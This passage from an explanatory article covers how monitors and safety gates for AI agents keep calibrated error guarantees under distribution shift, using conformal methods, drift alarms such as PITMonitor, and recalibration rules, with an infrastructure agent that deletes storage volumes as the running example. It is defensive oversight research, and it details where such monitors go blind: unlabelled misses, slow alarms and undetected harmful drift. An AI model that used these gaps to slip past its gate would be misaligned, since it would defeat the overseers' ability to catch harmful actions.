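Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, which they resampled to create a shift. The target was for 90% of the true values to lie within the predicted range. Without weights, 82.2% did. With the true weights the figure was 90.8%, and with estimated weights 91.0%. Results varied more between trials, however, because unequal weights make a sample worth fewer cases. A common approximation is

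$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the long-commands example, 20,000 old actions are worth about 4,300. Opoku and Banahene calculate this effective number of actions from similarity-based weights, and treat a low value as a warning that the threshold is fragile. They list simulations and a benchmark on a live agent that retrieves documents and calls tools, and say that accepted risk stayed below the limit in all their settings.

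Some guarantees need much more calibration data than the approximation above suggests. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), the ratio is about 21 for one small group of cases and 0.99 for the rest. The approximation puts the loss at roughly a sixth of the calibration set, but any bound that scales with the largest ratio is as weak as if the set were about 21 times smaller.

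Rare harm causes a similar problem. With weights, the condition for an allowed-harm limit becomes

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i L_i(t) + w(x)}{\sum_i w_i + w(x)} \le \alpha$$

where $L_i(t)$ is 1 if the gate misses harmful action $i$ at threshold $t$, and $x$ is the action awaiting a decision. If that action is a long command, its own weight of 20 uses up almost the entire allowance for a limit of 0.1%. The company could then accept no misses in its sample of 20,000, instead of 19.

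The method fails for actions the old agent never took, because the ratio would require dividing by zero and there are no old scores to reweight. This failure can go unnoticed when a classifier estimates the weights. In about 2% of cases in the wing test, one of the classifiers gave a probability of 1 that a measurement was new. That implies an infinite weight, so the researchers capped the probability at 0.99. A cap keeps the calculation running, but a company using one could overlook that it has no evidence about those actions.

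Reweighting also assumes that each kind of action is as harmful as before. If the new agent deletes volumes without checking them, the old labels on deletions are misleading at any weight. A change in the base rate alone is easier to handle, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies likelihood-ratio weights to that case too. If harmful actions became twice as common, each old miss would count about double, and the company could accept nine misses instead of 19, but it would first have to know the new base rate. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) mentions a method that estimates such a change from a classifier's predictions, without new labels. But the estimate is imprecise when harm is rare. If the infrastructure agent's harmful actions doubled from 55 to 110, the gate with a threshold of 0.5 would raise only about 35 flags beyond the usual 600, an increase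 that chance alone could produce.

### Giving recent cases more weight

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* takes a different approach. The company fixes the weights in advance, usually so that older cases count for less, and needs no likelihood ratio. The price is a weaker promise. The shortfall from the promised coverage is at most

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_{TV}(Z, Z^i)}{1 + \sum_i w_i}$$

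where $Z$ is the full sequence of cases, $Z^i$ is the same sequence with case $i$ and the newest case swapped, and $d_{TV}$ is the total-variation distance. If nothing has changed, the shortfall is zero and the original guarantee holds exactly. The likelihood-ratio method doesn't offer this if the company uses weights when there was no shift.

Suppose the company has labelled 700 actions by the new agent, and its old and new actions are 0.05 apart. If it gives each of its 20,000 old actions full weight, the bound on the shortfall is about 9 percentage points. If it gives each one a weight of 0.01, the bound is about 2 points. A shortfall of 2 points might be tolerable for a false-alarm target of 10%, but it makes a target of 1% meaningless.

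The weights can also fade gradually, with each case counting $\rho$ times as much as the one after it. The company can promise a false-alarm rate of 0.1% only if the weights add up to at least 999, so $\rho$ can't be below 0.999. At that value, half the total weight falls on the latest 700 actions, and the company has to label every day's work.

The method performed well on Australian electricity data, where ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch. It did worse in *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), which tests methods on medical exam and school mathematics questions rearranged, for instance, from easy to hard. A non-exchangeable conformal method exceeded its limit in all ten runs of one mathematics test, and ordinary conformal risk control did so in two others. The paper's own method, whose limit has to hold throughout a run, stayed within it in all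 16 tests.

### Adjusting the threshold as outcomes arrive

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, don't try to describe the shift at all. After each case, they change the error level $\alpha_t$ that they use to calculate the next threshold:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target, $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. An error makes the next threshold stricter, and a correct decision loosens it slightly. If the level falls below 0, the method becomes so strict that no error is possible, and the level climbs again. It therefore never leaves the range from $-\gamma$ to $1+\gamma$, and adding up all the steps gives

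$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

This guarantee holds for any sequence of cases, however conditions change, but it covers only the long-run average. With the researchers' step size of 0.005 and a false-alarm target of 1%, the infrastructure company could be sure after 19,900 actions, or four weeks, only that its average false-alarm rate had been within one percentage point of the target.

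For missed harm, that step size would make the gate almost unusable. With a limit of 0.1%, one miss lowers $\alpha_t$ from 0.001 to about −0.004, and the gate stops every action. Each correct decision raises $\alpha_t$ by only 0.000005, so it takes 800 actions, more than a day's work, to get back above zero. Gibbs and Candès chose the step size for a 10% error rate. With a much smaller one, the gate would avoid the shutdown but respond to an update far more slowly.

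The method also requires the outcome of every case. If nobody checks the actions that the gate allows, the company records no misses and the level keeps rising. After about 360 actions, or half a day, it would pass 0.28%, the point at which this gate no longer stops anything.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility, where the outcome is known by the next day. It worked well on all 12 stocks, including during the 2008 financial crisis. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) notes that much of the original theory assumes a fixed set of reference scores, even though the recent scores are the relevant ones after a shift.

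*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested adaptive inference on language models that extract names from text or answer trivia questions. When the data changed gradually, a fixed threshold exceeded the error limit in 15 of 25 settings, and the adaptive threshold exceeded it in one. When the researchers switched to a different dataset without recalibrating, both exceeded it in 14 of 16 runs. The models' error rates on the new dataset were 40% to 84% against a limit of 10%, so the only way to comply was to withhold nearly every answer. Moving a gate to a very different agent may be more like switching datasets than like gradual change.

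### Margins and separate groups

A company can also make the threshold strict enough to still hold after a shift of a given size. Gibbs and Candès describe a method by Cauchois and colleagues that finds a stricter level that works for every new distribution within a chosen distance of the old one. The method's weakness is that it doesn't use data to estimate this distance, so the company has to choose it.

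In a simple version, the infrastructure company could assume that no kind of missed harm will become more than three times as common. To keep allowed harm below 0.1% after the update, it would calibrate the threshold to 0.033% beforehand. With 20,000 actions, the 95% bound would then permit at most two misses instead of 12, so the threshold of 0.3, which misses four, would no longer pass. This margin would still be too small if missed harm became five times as common.

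Setting a separate threshold for each group of actions protects against a common kind of shift, in which the agent changes how often it takes actions from each group. If the harm rate within every group is below the limit, the overall rate is too, whatever the mix of groups, so the company doesn't have to estimate the size of the shift. For example, the guarantee still holds if an agent starts to delete volumes more often and restart servers less often, as long as its new deletions resemble the old ones. The company has to sort each action into a group before the action runs, and the guarantee doesn't cover groups that didn't exist at calibration.

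Rahman and colleagues ran the main test of this on agents. Their separate thresholds for each kind of argument held in all eight shifted conditions, whereas simplified versions of two existing defences stayed within the limit in 61% and 48% of cases on average. Even so, Rahman and colleagues claim a guarantee only for thresholds recalibrated after the shift. For credentials, which were rare, the lowest limit the method could have guaranteed ranged from 6.7% to 63.6%, depending on the model.

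### Alarms that a company can check every day

All these methods work better if the company knows when something has changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as change-point detection, in which the data follow one distribution until an unknown moment and another afterwards. The change may come from the model, its tools, its documents or the policy on refusals.

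An ordinary significance test is unsuitable for daily use. If the company tests at the 5% level every day and the results are independent, it has a 51% chance of at least one false warning within two weeks. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents an alarm called PITMonitor that a company can check after every case, indefinitely, with a total chance of a false warning below 5%.

PITMonitor watches a model that predicts probabilities. For each case, it calculates where the true outcome fell within the predicted distribution, as a number between 0 and 1. It then ranks this number among all earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The monitor bets on where the next rank will fall, using a histogram of past ranks, and the bet pays $e_t$ for each unit staked. In a stable stream, the average payoff is 1, so no strategy makes money in the long run. After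 a change the ranks bunch together, and the bets start to win. The monitor keeps a running total

$$M_t = e_t\left(M_{t-1} + \frac{1}{t(t+1)}\right)$$

and raises the alarm when the total reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% limit. The added fraction is a small new stake at every step, because nobody knows when the change will come. A theorem known as Ville's inequality ensures that, in a stable stream, the total ever reaches 20 with a probability of at most 5%.

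Farran compared PITMonitor with seven existing detectors on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after. ADWIN, which adjusts the length of the period it examines, performed best of the seven.

| Type of change | Average delay of PITMonitor (cases) | Average delay of ADWIN (cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt, affecting all inputs | 77 | 27 |
| Gradual, affecting all inputs | 189 | 27 |
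| Spreading in three steps from part of the inputs | 1,919 | 115 |

PITMonitor detected 96.2% of changes of each type, and ADWIN detected 99.1%. In the remaining streams (3.8% and 0.9%), the detector had raised a false alarm before the change. ADWIN was better on every measure here, but its delay was the same for abrupt and gradual changes, which is odd because every other detector was slower on gradual ones. PITMonitor's advantage is that its limit on false alarms holds however long the stream lasts.

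The delays come from synthetic data and a model that predicted a number, so they are only a rough guide for a gate, but they still show the difficulty with misses. If each case had to be a harmful action, a delay of 77 cases would last more than five weeks at the infrastructure company, and one of 1,919 cases more than two and a half years. The company could instead base an alarm on the ranks of the checker's scores for all actions, which needs no labels. That alarm would respond quickly if the scores of harmless actions rose, but not if the agent's actions became more harmful while their scores stayed the same.

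PITMonitor is also slow to detect a change after a long stable period. The stake placed at case 20,000 is so small that it has to grow to about 8 billion times its size to set off the alarm. If each case after the change multiplied the stake by the same factor, this would take between seven and eight times as many cases as a stake of 1 would need to reach 20. A company that knows the date of an update can avoid this delay by placing a full stake on that date, but it can't do this for silent updates. The alarm also goes off when a model improves, so someone has to check whether the model got better or worse.

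Xin and colleagues argue that one general alarm isn't enough, because the system may miss more harm even when the overall mix of cases hardly changes. Their system for moderating toxic comments has several monitors, including one for the allowed-harm rate, which is the share of all comments that are toxic and missed. Measuring this rate requires labels. When labels are late or unavailable in live use, they suggest substitutes such as delayed reviews and disagreement between models. An update starts when any one of seven measures exceeds its limit. If each measure had an independent 5% chance of a false warning, about 30% of checks would produce at least one.

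### Calibrating the alarm itself

An alarm also needs a threshold, and Narayanan and Nagaraj show that one way of setting it can cause far too many false alarms. Their monitor turns an agent's written reasoning into vectors, averages them over 500 approved runs, and compares that average with the average of the latest 100 live runs. A company might set the alarm's threshold by repeatedly splitting the 500 approved runs into halves, measuring the difference between the halves each time, and taking the 95th percentile of those differences. This threshold was meant to flag 5% of unchanged agents, but in the simulation it flagged about 90% of those in the highest risk tier.

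The cause is the size of the samples. The variance of the difference between two averages is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}$$

This is 0.008 for two halves of 250 runs and 0.012 for 500 runs against 100, so the live distance is about 50% larger on average, even if the agent hasn't changed. Because the vectors have 128 dimensions, the distance varies little between samples. The 95th percentile for the two halves is only about 20% above their average, so nearly every live comparison exceeds it.

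The mistake can also hide real changes. The lowest risk tier had only 50 approved runs, so the halves were smaller than the live sample. This made the threshold more than twice as high as it should have been, and the alarm for one agent that had drifted called only for a review instead of immediate quarantine.

The remedy is to copy the live comparison exactly when setting the threshold. The company draws 500 runs at random from the approved set, with replacement, then draws another 100 the same way and measures the distance between the two samples. It repeats this 1,000 times and uses the 95th percentile of the distances as the threshold. With thresholds set this way, the monitor passed all ten unchanged agents and flagged all seven that had drifted. The test used artificial vectors and large simulated drift, so it shows that the correction works but not that the monitor would catch subtle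 changes in a real agent. The method also assumes that live runs are exchangeable with the approved ones, which may fail if the work varies from week to week.

The infrastructure company could make the same mistake with a simple count of flags. In the bell-curve example, the gate raises 240 flags in four weeks, and chance would rarely raise a four-week total by more than about 11%. A single day averages 8.4 flags, and if the company applied the 11% tolerance to each day, an unchanged gate would exceed it on a third of days.

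Narayanan and Nagaraj also separate a warning from a shutdown. If the distance is up to 1.5 times the threshold, a person reviews the agent while it keeps working. If the distance is larger, or nobody resolves the warning within a set number of days, the agent is quarantined. For an agent that can delete storage volumes, the company could require approval for every irreversible action during the review.

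### Recalibrating or replacing the checker

If an alarm proves to be real, a new threshold is enough as long as the checker still ranks harmful actions above harmless ones as well as it did before. If the ranking has become worse, the company has to get a better checker or return to the old version.

Rahman and Tabassum turn this choice into a rule. Their system does nothing when the measured drift is small. After moderate drift, it recalibrates if the predicted probabilities have become inaccurate. After severe drift, it retrains the model, and also recalibrates if accuracy has suffered. On 1.35 million loans, with one decision a year for nine years, the version they chose cut retraining-related costs by about 73% compared with retraining every year. They assumed that retraining costs five times as much as recalibration. They also chose the version using results from the same nine years,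 so the saving may be smaller on new data.

Lenders eventually learn which loans were repaid, but a missed harmful action goes unnoticed unless it causes visible damage or someone checks. The rule is also risky for a gate because it does nothing after small drift, even if accuracy has collapsed. This would happen if an agent began deleting live volumes with the same commands it once used for empty ones. The company would have to let measured misses trigger a recalibration even when drift is small, and keep labelling a random sample of allowed actions in weeks when no alarm goes off.
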